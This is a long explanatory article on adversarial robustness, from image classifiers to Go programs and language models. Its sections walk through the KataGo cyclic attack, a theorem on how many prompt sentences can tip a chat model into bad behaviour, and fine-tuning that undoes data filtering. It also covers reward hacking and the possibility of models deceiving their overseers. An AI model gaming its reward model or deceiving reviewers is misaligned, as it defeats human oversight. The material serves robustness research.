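With extra images, standard accuracy rose by 5.8 points and robust accuracy by 8.7, which fits the idea that robustness takes more data. Combining networks can further reduce the standard accuracy lost in making them robust. MixedNUTS, a 2024 method that mixes the outputs of two classifiers, reaches 95.19% standard accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy in the tables of Croce and colleagues. But its standard accuracy is still below that of the best ordinary networks, which now get nearly every unaltered CIFAR-10 image right.

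### When the old label no longer fits

*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* explains how keeping the original labels on attacked images can create label noise even in flawless data. For example, everyone might call a picture a cat before the inner attack, but one person in ten might call it a dog afterward. If many training images change this way and keep their original labels, the effect resembles having 10% wrong labels. Slight ambiguity across the training set is enough, even if no single image becomes a clear picture of something else.

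For an idealised attacker that knows the true probability of each label, the paper proves a lower bound on the share of wrong labels. Leaving out a term that shrinks as the training set grows, it has the form

$$\text{label noise}\ \ge\ a\,\varepsilon\,(1-q)-b\,\varepsilon^2$$

where q is the average probability of the assigned label given the original image, and a and b depend on how sharply the label probabilities change. For small budgets, the bound rises with ε and with the ambiguity of the original images. If every image has only one possible label, then q = 1 and the bound guarantees no label noise at all. An attack could still make such images ambiguous, but this theorem does not prove that it must.

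The argument helps explain robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack on test images starts to fall partway through adversarial training. To isolate the effect of the labels, the researchers altered 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, using an adversarially trained network, then trained a new network on them normally. With a budget of 16/255, the new network overfitted noticeably, while networks trained on the original images, or on images with much larger random noise, did not. Robust overfitting weakened with smaller budgets or with images that other networks classified easily.

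Their remedy replaces the fixed label of an altered image with the probabilities that an adversarially trained network predicts for it. This reduced robust overfitting, but the labels then depend on another network's predictions, which can also be wrong.

### What more computing power would buy

The best CIFAR-10 entry in the RobustBench table in May 2026 was still the 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues, with a robust accuracy of 73.71%. The table may be missing newer results, since a February 2026 copy of the RobustBench repository page (Croce and colleagues) lists the last update as 11 months earlier.

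Bartoldson and colleagues arrived at this network by studying how robustness grows with scale. They adversarially trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, which came from image generators of varying quality. They then fitted the test loss to a formula with N parameters and D training images:

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

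The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E does not. Poorer synthetic images raise E and change how much each additional image helps.

The formula led to better use of computing power. A network less than a third the size of the previous record holder raised robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.59% with the same training budget. With good synthetic images, the best network size and the best dataset size grew at roughly the same rate. Training the record network took 300 million different synthetic images, mixed with real ones, and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

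The fitted formula implies, however, that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited synthetic images as good as real ones. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. That is up to a billion times the computation used to set the record, so the estimate holds only if the curve continues far beyond the experiments. It also assumes adversarial training of one family of networks, and a better method could change the curve.

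To find out why the curve might stop at 90%, three of the researchers tried to classify the altered versions of the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. They got about 64% right on average. Assuming they would also have recognised all 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the projected limit.

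The researchers judged 727 of the altered images invalid because too few of the four raters could recognise the original class. In 39% of these, the attack had made the image look like an object of another class, and most of the raters made the same mistake as the network. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%. An attack within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can therefore change the correct label, at least when it targets a robust network.

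The match between the two 90% figures is weaker evidence than it appears. The raters were a few members of the team, and people misclassified some of these small, blurry pictures even when they were unaltered. The altered images were made to fool this network, and an attack designed against people might lower their accuracy further. The study shows that 100% is the wrong target for this benchmark, but invalid images account for only 727 of the network's 2,629 failures.

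### Guarantees from random noise

Certified methods replace the search for attacks with a proof. RobustBench excludes defences with random outputs, because many of them only make gradient attacks harder, but Croce and colleagues acknowledge that some come with provable guarantees, such as the method of Cohen and colleagues (2019). This method, randomized smoothing, makes many copies of an input, adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy, and returns the answer that a network gives most often. If that answer has a probability of at least p under the noise, with p above one half, then no change shorter than

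$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

in the ℓ2 norm can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. The guarantee holds for any network, because a small shift of the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, which limits how much the share of votes can change.

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the guaranteed distance is 0.58, which exceeds the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. But an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74. Covering that with the same p would require a σ of about 0.75, three-quarters of a pixel's full range, and a network can hardly recognise anything through so much noise. The guarantee also has a small chance of being wrong, because the method estimates p from a finite number of copies. The guarantee is only that the answer will not change, which helps only if the answer was right. Each answer also requires running the network many times.

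### Changes outside the training budget

Both adversarial training and certificates protect against changes that someone has to specify in advance, including how large they can be. When Schmidt and colleagues trained networks with different limits on the size of the change, the networks trained with the largest limit were the most robust at almost every size of attack. Ordinary networks usually had the best accuracy on unaltered inputs.

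Robustness to one kind of change may not carry over to another. Croce and colleagues tested networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images under heavy simulated fog, which no attacker had tailored to any network. An ordinary network classified 74.4% of the images correctly, while three networks trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks scored 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. All three are far more robust than the ordinary network to ℓ∞ attacks within their intended budget. Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, which improves average accuracy across the full collection of blurs, noise, weather effects and other corruptions. A developer can also train on several kinds of attack at once, but the objective still covers only the changes the developer thought to include.

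## When is a system only as robust as its worst behaviour?

How much a weakness matters depends on what determines the inputs. If fog appears in a camera's images only because of the weather, a developer can estimate how often that will happen and accept some errors. But an attacker who can choose between fog, pixel changes and anything else will pick whatever the network handles worst. This is why people often say that a system is only as robust as its worst behaviour. That claim depends on several assumptions about the attacker, and it can be badly wrong when those assumptions are false.

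### From average error to the worst input

The argument begins with an attacker who chooses the input. Average error weights each mistake by how often the distribution D produces that input, but D has no say in what an attacker submits. If A is the set of all inputs available to the attacker, the two ways of measuring failure are

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\big(f\text{ fails on }x\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{x\in A}\ \mathbf 1\big[f\text{ fails on }x\big]$$

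The expression on the right equals 1 if f fails on even one input in A, and 0 if it never fails.

Robust accuracy lies between average-case and worst-case performance, because the attacker chooses the change but the photograph is still drawn at random from the data distribution D. An attacker who can also choose the photograph needs only one that is vulnerable. Against that attacker, a network with 99% robust accuracy fails just as one with 0% does, although a vulnerable photograph may take longer to find.

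The attacker must also be able to find a failure. Suppose a system fails on 1 in 10,000 inputs, and the attacker has no better method than trying inputs at random. The chance of at least one failure in 50,000 independent tries is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{50{,}000}\approx 1-e^{-5}\approx 99.3\%$$

A developer who tests the same system on 10,000 random inputs has a 37% chance of seeing no failures. This holds only if the tries are independent. If all the failures concern a subject the attacker never thinks of, 50,000 attempts will reveal none of them.

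Feedback makes the search for errors much faster. The ReLU network for the two spheres made no errors on 20 million random points. Even if its error rate had been as high as 1.5 in 10 million, random guessing would have needed about 31 million tries for a 99% chance of finding an error. PGD found errors by following the gradient from ordinary points.

Finally, an attacker must be able to benefit from a single failure of the system and lose little from unsuccessful attempts. When all these conditions hold, improving the system's average performance does not necessarily make it safer. In one training run on the spheres, the average loss fell while the worst-case loss rose. A theorem about rare behaviours of language models, discussed below, relies on related reasoning.

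*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) gives two reasons for studying the worst case. First, a model that is robust in the worst case withstands every attack within the threat model, which specifies what the attacker can do and know. Second, the worst case is a property of the model itself, whereas the result of any particular attack depends partly on how good the attack is.

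### Several kinds of attack at once

An attacker who can choose between types of change needs only one of them to work. Suppose a model withstands one type on 90% of inputs, another on 85% and a third on 80%. Out of 1,000 inputs, the three attacks succeed on 100, 150 and 200. If the 200 include all the others, the model withstands everything on 800 inputs, or 80%. If the three groups don't overlap at all, attacks succeed on 450 inputs and the figure is only 55%. In general, if rᵢ is the robust accuracy against attack type i, the robust accuracy against all of them together satisfies

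$$\max\Big(0,\;1-\sum_i(1-r_i)\Big)\ \le\ r_{\text{all}}\ \le\ \min_i r_i$$

If success against each type were independent of the others, the example would give 61%. Researchers can't tell from the separate figures alone where in this range a model lies, so they have to count the inputs that withstand every attack.

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) covers attacks limited by the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute sizes of all the changes. The paper's ℓ1 budget of 12 for CIFAR-10 lets an attacker change a dozen values by their full range, which is impossible under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 because no value can change by more than 0.03. But changing all 3,072 values by 0.03 has an ℓ1 size of about 92, far over the ℓ1 budget. Since each budget allows attacks that the other rules out, a network can be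 robust within only one of them.

A developer can train against several attacks by running each one separately and using the most harmful result, or by training on all the results. Maini and colleagues found that these methods often left a network strong against some attack types and weak against others. Their alternative, multi steepest descent, combines the attacks at every step by computing one candidate change to the current altered image for each norm and keeping the one with the highest loss. Training on these attacks gave a robust accuracy of 47.0% against all three attack types on CIFAR-10, compared with 40.6% for the simpler combinations. On MNIST, with different budgets, it gave 58.4%, compared with at most 42.1% for earlier methods.

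More recent measurements show how close the combined figure can come to the lowest separate one. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, tested a network on CIFAR-100 with AutoAttack and found these accuracies:

| Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 58.34% |
| ℓ2 attack, budget 0.5 | 36.48% |
| ℓ1 attack, budget 12 | 28.40% |
| ℓ∞ attack, budget 8/255 | 19.71% |
| All three attacks | 18.23% |

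More than nine-tenths of the images that withstood the ℓ∞ attack also withstood the other two. If the results had been independent, only about 2% of images would have withstood all three. Evidently, some images are easy for the network to classify whatever the attack, and others are hard. The share that withstood all three attacks was still 2.37 percentage points higher than that of the strongest earlier method in the comparison. On ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs, it was 39.65%, an improvement of 2.13 points.

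The design of this network also illustrates the worst-case argument. Zhang and Wang trained one network against ℓ1 attacks and another against ℓ∞ attacks, then found a continuous path of intermediate networks between them. They took several specialised parts, called experts, from points along this path and added routers that choose one expert for each image at each of several layers. An attacker might alter an image so that a router sends it to an expert with little resistance to that type of attack, so an expert with one serious weakness could have made the whole network worse, even if it handled its own type of attack well. Zhang and Wang therefore used only points where the lowest of the three robust accuracies was within two percentage points of the best available.

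Adding more types of attack to training doesn't always help, because defences can interfere with one another. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) considers 21 attacks. In its experiment, a CIFAR-10 network already trained to resist ℓ∞ changes was trained for three more epochs against one type of attack, then tested for the effect on the others. Training against norm-bounded attacks improved resistance to most of the attacks that imitate natural changes to a picture, but training against most of the natural changes tended to reduce resistance to norm-bounded attacks.

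### A superhuman program that loses to a weak player

Go is a cleaner test of whether excellent average performance protects against an attacker. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board, usually with 19 × 19 points. A player captures a group of stones by occupying all the empty points next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The opponent always tries to win, so one might expect a very strong player to be hard to exploit.

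KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates each player's chance of winning. Before each move, KataGo uses the network to search possible continuations, and the number of visits measures how much it searches. Wang and colleagues estimate that with more than 128 visits per move, it plays better than any human.

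Researchers attacked the Go program KataGo by training another program, the adversary, in games against a fixed copy of it. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and when it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to its weights. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

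In this attack, the adversary can make any legal move, so the rules of Go define the set A of available inputs. There is no perturbation budget, unlike in the attacks on images. The adversary steers the game towards positions that KataGo misjudges.

The first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by getting KataGo to pass while behind on points. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. When the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, this adversary lost every game.

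They repeated the attack against the program with the new rule and got a different strategy, the cyclic attack. The adversary builds a small group of stones and leads KataGo to surround it with a ring of its own stones. It then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often recognises the danger only one move before the capture. These are the results against the original program, without the added rule:

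| KataGo's search per move | Games played | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so they are uncertain by more than ten percentage points either way. But the adversary clearly kept winning at levels of search that few people could use, since 10 million visits take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1 million visits, each at the last point where it could have won. With a billion visits, KataGo still chose a losing move in all five.

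The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo only by exploiting a particular weakness. Training the adversary took 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, which is still a substantial amount.

People can use the weakness too. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the cyclic attack from records of the adversary's games and used it without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program that was then the strongest available on a public Go server. He also won after giving that program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to win. He then beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits each.

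The adversary program itself transferred less well to other Go programs. Without further training, it won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 games against ELF OpenGo. Even these win rates are notable, because the best human players almost never beat such programs.

### In what sense was the Go data flawless?

KataGo learns by playing games against itself. At the end of each game, a computer applies the rules and records the winner, so this label is exactly right. The label doesn't depend on anyone judging an ambiguous picture, and nobody had tampered with the games. KataGo can also generate as many games as its developers can pay for.

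But KataGo's training labels can accurately record its self-play and still be wrong about a position. The result of a game shows who won when two copies of KataGo continued from that position, not who would win with the best play. If neither copy recognises that it can capture a ring of stones, the ring survives, and the result counts as evidence that such rings are safe. The network also learns which moves to suggest by imitating KataGo's own search, which can be mistaken.

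Self-play also fails the requirement of faithful sampling, because its games come from a different distribution than games against the adversary. Wang and colleagues conjecture that this is why KataGo misjudged the passing attack so badly. In 250 games, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its last move, but it won only 1.2% of them. The adversary's network, trained on games of this kind, estimated the adversary's chance of winning at 98.6%, close to the actual 98.8%. A neural network can evidently judge these positions if it learns from enough of them.

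The Go example shows that correctly scored games and superhuman average play aren't enough to make a program robust when the opponent chooses the positions. It can't show that a model trained on data that is flawless in every respect would remain vulnerable. Choosing better training positions in advance would be difficult, because the attacker trains after the program is finished and looks for whatever that program handles badly, so the distribution of test inputs depends on the model being tested.

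### Attempts to defend Go programs

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. This gradually made the program resistant to the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a version from May 2023 with 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against versions with the new defence. The retrained adversary won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different form of the same attack.

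In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo, which had at least twice as much of this training. In one case, training an adversary further raised its win rate from 0% to 92%, using 8% of the computation spent on the defence. They also found a new "gift attack", in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. This attack worked much less well when KataGo searched more.

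They then tried to anticipate new attacks. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself. The final program usually beat all the earlier adversaries, but the final adversary still won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits. Training that adversary took 26% as much computation as training the program it attacked.

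The researchers also tested whether the network's architecture caused the vulnerability. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes small neighbourhoods of the board, and its developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule that fails for large groups. Tseng and colleagues instead trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached the level of top human players but was still vulnerable. The original adversary, without any further training, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits.

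| Defence | Defended program's search | Best reported attack at that setting |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic positions in self-play, May 2023 | 4,096 visits | 47% |
| Cyclic positions in self-play, December 2023 | 4,096 visits | 65% |
| Cyclic positions in self-play, December 2023 | 512 visits | 91% (gift attack) |
| More attack positions in self-play, May 2024 | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 visits | 42% |
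| Vision transformer | 65,536 visits | 78% |

None of these defences stopped newly trained attacks, but some made attacking harder. After the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained a new adversary. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

To a person, the variants of the cyclic attack look much alike and are about equally easy to deal with. The programs seem to have learned to recognise particular examples without learning the general idea. Tseng and colleagues ruled out convolutional networks as the cause. They consider self-play a likely cause, because an opponent with the same strength and habits gives a program little reason to explore unusual positions, but they did not test this by training a comparable program without self-play.

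Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation. In the nine-round experiment, the attacks took 18 times as much computation as the defences. If researchers could generate varied attacks with less computation, a program could train against far more of them. Tseng and colleagues think this might eventually make a Go program fully robust, though they also suggest replacing ordinary self-play with methods that train against a varied population of opponents.

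### Where the argument stops applying

No Go program meets the worst-case standard if it is taken literally. Nobody can compute perfect play, so every program must have a losing mistake somewhere, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. It is more useful to ask how much effort it takes to find and exploit one. Tseng and colleagues therefore count a program as more robust if an attacker needs more computation to train a successful adversary. They also consider whether the program makes losing mistakes that a person would avoid, and whether more search during a game helps it overcome its weaknesses.

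A defender can raise the cost by limiting the number of attempts. In the earlier example, 50,000 tries gave the attacker a 99% chance of success. Now suppose that each failed try also carries a 1% chance that the defender will notice and exclude the attacker for good. The attacker will then usually be caught after about 100 tries, and the chance of succeeding first is

$$\frac{0.0001}{0.0001+0.9999\times 0.01}\approx 1\%$$

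This protection disappears if the attacker can return under another name or practise on a private copy. In the Go experiments, the researchers could play as many games as they liked against a program that never changed. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a defence could update itself while the attacker is still searching for a weakness.

Layers of protection can also keep one component's worst behaviour from becoming the whole system's. Suppose an attack has to pass three checks, each of which misses 1% of attacks. If their failures are independent, all three miss only one attack in a million, and the probability that at least one of 50,000 random tries succeeds is about 5%. But if all three miss the same attacks, 1% still get through, as they would with a single check.

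Separately trained networks often share weaknesses. In Nakkiran's experiment, ordinary PGD attacks that fooled one network on nearly every image also fooled a newly trained one about half the time. In Zhang and Wang's results, the same images tend to withstand several different attacks, and this overlap helps a single model that faces all of them. A similar overlap between several models would hurt a defender who relies on them to catch one another's mistakes. An attacker who knows all the checks can also search for an input that passes every one, and failure rates measured on random attacks would then be a poor guide to how often the attacker succeeds.

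Failures also differ in the harm they do. A filter that lets through one unwanted advertisement in 10,000 does little harm, and its average error describes that harm well. If one mistake reveals a password that opens a whole network, the worst case matters far more than the average. Between these cases, a developer has to consider both how much harm each failure does and how easily an attacker can cause it. A developer who counts every failure as equal could spend effort on harmless mistakes while neglecting dangerous ones.

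In many uses there is no attacker. A camera's sensor adds noise to every picture, but nothing steers that noise in the most damaging direction. Rossolini (2026), in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, asks whether an adversarial example fairly estimates the risk from random changes of the same size or is only an unusual worst case. His analysis uses a range of random distributions, from one in which all directions are equally likely to ones that a parameter κ concentrates increasingly around the adversarial direction.

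Rossolini also proposes an attack that looks for errors under conditions closer to uniform noise. In tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, successful attacks only sometimes reflected a real risk from random changes. Adversarial and random changes can differ greatly in their effects, as in the linear illustration, where random changes mostly cancelled out. Low robust accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a system will fail under accidental noise.

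### Models trained against another model's judgement

A training process can search for a model's mistakes even without a human attacker. FAR.AI, the research organisation behind much of the work on Go, makes this argument in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). The argument concerns alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Many alignment methods use a helper model to train or check the main model, which will act in the world.

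A common example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which answers they prefer. Further training then adjusts the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model overrates some bad answers, producing them can raise the score as much as producing good ones. Training can therefore steer the main model towards the reward model's errors, even though nobody intends an attack and the main model has no hidden aim. Researchers call this reward hacking.

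The earlier arithmetic shows why rare errors can matter here. Suppose a reward model greatly overrates 1 in 10,000 answers, and a developer generates 50,000 independent answers and keeps the one with the highest score. There is a 99% chance that at least one is overrated. If an overrated answer scores higher than all the good ones, the developer will select an overrated answer, even though the reward model was right 99.99% of the time.

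According to the essay, the risk depends on whether the main model is able to exploit the helper and whether its training gives it an incentive to do so. The authors rated several approaches, and describe the ratings as subjective:

| Approach | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, in which AI helps people to supervise AI | Medium | High | High |
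| Imitating human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Building a stronger model from copies of one that imitates people | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing a model with separate tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Imitation is less risky because training rewards the model for matching examples, not for getting a high score from a helper, but it reaches only about human performance. An auditing tool gives the main model no direct training signal. However, if developers use the results to decide which training runs to stop or change, they may still select a model that passes the audit without being safe.

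The essay itself raises several doubts. The process searching for errors may be much less capable than a determined attacker, since it is sometimes only gradient descent. People can also correct a reward model during training, although the main model may find new errors faster than people can fix them, or learn to deceive people too. And if the main model's goals are sound, its own vulnerability to attack isn't necessarily dangerous.

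The evidence for the central assumption, that helpers will remain exploitable, is also indirect. Go programs and image classifiers may be unusually vulnerable, or present models may be exploitable because they are still incompetent in some ways. Capability and robustness often improve together, so later systems might lose many of these weaknesses. The paper's March 2023 estimates were a 20% chance that researchers would solve the problem before AI transformed society, 45% that they would do so afterwards, and 35% that they never would. "Solved" here meant only that nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, so lesser errors could remain.

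Training the helper on attacks is an obvious remedy, but it requires correct labels for those attacks. An image classifier's developer can usually assume that a slightly altered cat is still a cat, but developers have no similar rule for judging how good a strange new answer or plan is. Asking people to judge every case is slow and assumes that they can't be fooled themselves. Alignment methods that would still work with a vulnerable helper may be more promising, but they need more research before anyone can rely on them.

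## Does cleaning a language model's training text make it robust?

Data filtering removes unwanted text before training. The argument for it is that a language model that has never read how to make a weapon should be unlikely to explain how, whatever the prompt. Experiments support this for specialised knowledge. Filtering does much less against tendencies, such as complying with harmful requests, and in some tests it made them worse.

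### From altered pictures to hostile prompts

An attacker who alters a photograph usually has to keep the change within a set limit, but most tests of language models put no limit on the prompt. This is because text has no good equivalent of the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 norm, as Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. Counting changed words doesn't show how much the meaning has changed, since adding "not" can reverse it.

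Failure is also harder to define. A language model fails when it does something its developers tried to prevent, but people can disagree about whether it has. For example, it may agree to a harmful request but give useless instructions. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests the model complies with, and often use another language model to judge the replies. Schwinn and colleagues cite work in which such judges did only slightly better than guessing. Some benchmarks also count copying protected text as a failure, although some developers never trained their models to avoid it.

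Automatic attacks are weaker on text than on images. PGD can change a pixel's value gradually, but there is nothing halfway between two words, and the number of possible prompts grows exponentially with their length. An attack on an image classifier should always succeed when there is no limit on the changes, so if it fails, researchers know the test is faulty. Automatic attacks on language models can fail even without a limit, while skilled people still succeed. A low success rate for automatic attacks on a language model is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than high robust accuracy is for an image classifier.

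### A theorem about rare behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that under certain assumptions, making a bad behaviour rare does not make a model safe from hostile prompts. They treat the model as a probability distribution P over texts and split it into two parts:

$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+$$

P₋ is the ill-behaved part, P₊ is the better-behaved part, and α is the weight of P₋ before the model receives a prompt. You can think of the parts as different sources of training text, such as abusive forums and encyclopedias. Training a model to refuse harmful requests reduces α.

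A prompt s changes the weights by Bayes' rule, because it is evidence about which kind of text the model is continuing:

$$\frac{\text{weight of }P_-\text{ after }s}{\text{weight of }P_+\text{ after }s}=\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\times\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

Suppose each sentence of the prompt is e (about 2.72) times as likely under P₋ as under P₊, which is one nat of evidence. Then n sentences multiply the odds of P₋ by eⁿ. If α is one in a million, the odds become even when n reaches ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8, so the attacker needs about 14 sentences. Five more raise the weight of P₋ above 99%. If the bad behaviour is a million times rarer, so that α is one in a million million, the attacker needs about 28 sentences to reach even odds, only twice as many.

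The amount of evidence in each sentence matters just as much. The table gives the number of sentences needed for even odds, rounded up:

| Starting weight α | 1 nat per sentence | 5 nats per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 7 | 2 |
| 1 in a million | 14 | 3 |
| 1 in a million million | 28 | 6 |

In the theorem, every sentence has a behaviour score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good). The average score of P₋ must be at most some negative number γ after any prompt, and each sentence drawn from P₋ must supply more than β nats of evidence on average. There is then a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, with a length of

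$$\frac1\beta\Big(\ln\frac1\alpha+\ln\frac1\varepsilon+\ln 4\Big)$$

sentences. With α at one in a million, β = 1 and ε = 0.1, this comes to about 18.

Some common precautions force an attacker to write a longer prompt but don't remove the weakness. A developer can generate n replies and show only the best-behaved one, which adds ln(n)/β sentences to the prompt the attacker needs, or about five for 100 replies when β = 1. Developers can also put instructions about good behaviour before the user's text, and the attacker's prompt must then grow roughly in proportion to the length of those instructions. In a conversation, the model's own refusals count as evidence for P₊, so the attacker has to write more to outweigh them.

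Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. Nobody can extract P₋ from a real model, so they substituted a copy fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller dataset) to behave badly. For behaviours such as being disagreeable, they estimated that ln(1/α) lies between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20, which puts even odds at between one and six sentences. In one experiment, the fitted curve predicted about three sentences, close to the length at which the model's behaviour actually turned bad.

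They also found that β was about five times smaller before the model was trained on human feedback. They conjecture that this training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behaviour. The table shows that if training reduced α from one in 1,000 to one in a million million but raised β from 1 to 5, the required prompt would shrink from seven sentences to six.

### Could filtering reduce α to zero?

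The theorem applies whenever α is above zero, however small it is. A language model gives nearly every string of words some probability, so it might seem that α can never be zero. But the mixture assumption is stricter than that. It implies that P(s) is at least αP₋(s) for every text s, and taking logarithms gives

$$\ln P_-(s)-\ln P(s)\ \le\ \ln\frac1\alpha$$

The left side measures how much better P₋ predicts the text than the model does. If α is one in a million, this gap can be at most 13.8 nats in total, even over a text as long as a book. If the gap grew by 0.1 nats per sentence, it would pass that limit after 138 sentences. A long enough text would also pass the limit for any smaller α, so the model would contain no such P₋.

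This makes the assumption plausible for some behaviours and doubtful for others. A model that has read a few pages of insults can probably predict the next insult as well as any specialist in abuse. In the Llama experiment, the gap between the chat model and its ill-behaved copy shrank towards zero as the prompt grew. But a model that knows no virology would keep predicting an expert's text less well than the expert would, at least where that text depends on facts not stated earlier in it. For such a model, α could be zero when P₋ stands for a competent expert. The theorem would then not apply, but this wouldn't prove the model safe, because a model that is always slightly worse than an expert might still give dangerous help.

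Other assumptions limit the result. P₋ has to behave badly after every possible prompt, which rules out a part of the model that misbehaves only on certain subjects. Each bad sentence in the prompt must also keep adding evidence that distinguishes P₋ from P₊, but it may add less if P₊ gives bad sentences a higher probability after many of them. Wolf and colleagues extend the theorem to cases where the evidence per sentence fades gradually, but the required prompt length then grows differently. A limit on prompt length could protect a model whose α is small enough. The theorem concerns only the next sentence the model writes and doesn't cover a separate program that blocks suspicious prompts.

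If the parts of the mixture were separate sources of text, deleting every ill-behaved source would remove P₋. In practice, a filter will miss some documents, and harmless ones may contain pieces of the same knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether dangerous abilities can arise from text that has passed a filter. It cites evidence that language models can work out general knowledge from scattered information.

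Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured how well filtering training text can keep a model from learning a subject, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous one. Removing individual tokens (words or parts of words) instead of whole documents reduced medical ability just as much while harming other abilities less. The effect grew with the size of the model. For their largest models, filtering slowed the learning of medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would have, but the models could still learn some.

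### Models that never read about dangerous biology

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered text. For the others, a program first checked every document against a list of terms associated with dangerous biology. The stricter filter deleted every document it flagged, about 8% of those in the main stage of training. A milder version sent flagged documents from the last stage of training to a second program, which kept some based on their content. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

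The researchers tested what the models had learned with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, so they dropped every question that other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining 868 questions, the unfiltered model scored about 44% and the mildly filtered one 34%, compared with 25% for guessing. In a harder version that didn't show the options side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. On a broad test of general knowledge, the unfiltered model scored 45.7% and the mildly filtered one 44.7%.

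O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models, as an attacker with a copy of the weights could do with any text. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, but the filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. However, the attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and anyone able to run it could easily run it for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good training text would be harder to obtain than computing time, because creating the dataset they used and its tests had cost more than $200,000.

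Filtering did much less to stop the models from using information given to them in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 new questions, each with a passage containing the answer. When the prompt included the passage, the filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered one. So a model that doesn't know a fact can still use it once it is supplied, for instance by a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person with the same search tool could also find the passage, so the model may add little danger.

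Circuit breaking, a method applied after training, disrupts a network's internal activity when it processes harmful material. Unlike the filtered models, models treated this way often failed to use the passage in the prompt. But fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, while the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology stayed the same. Models with both protections did best overall, though none withstood hostile fine-tuning combined with a passage in the prompt.

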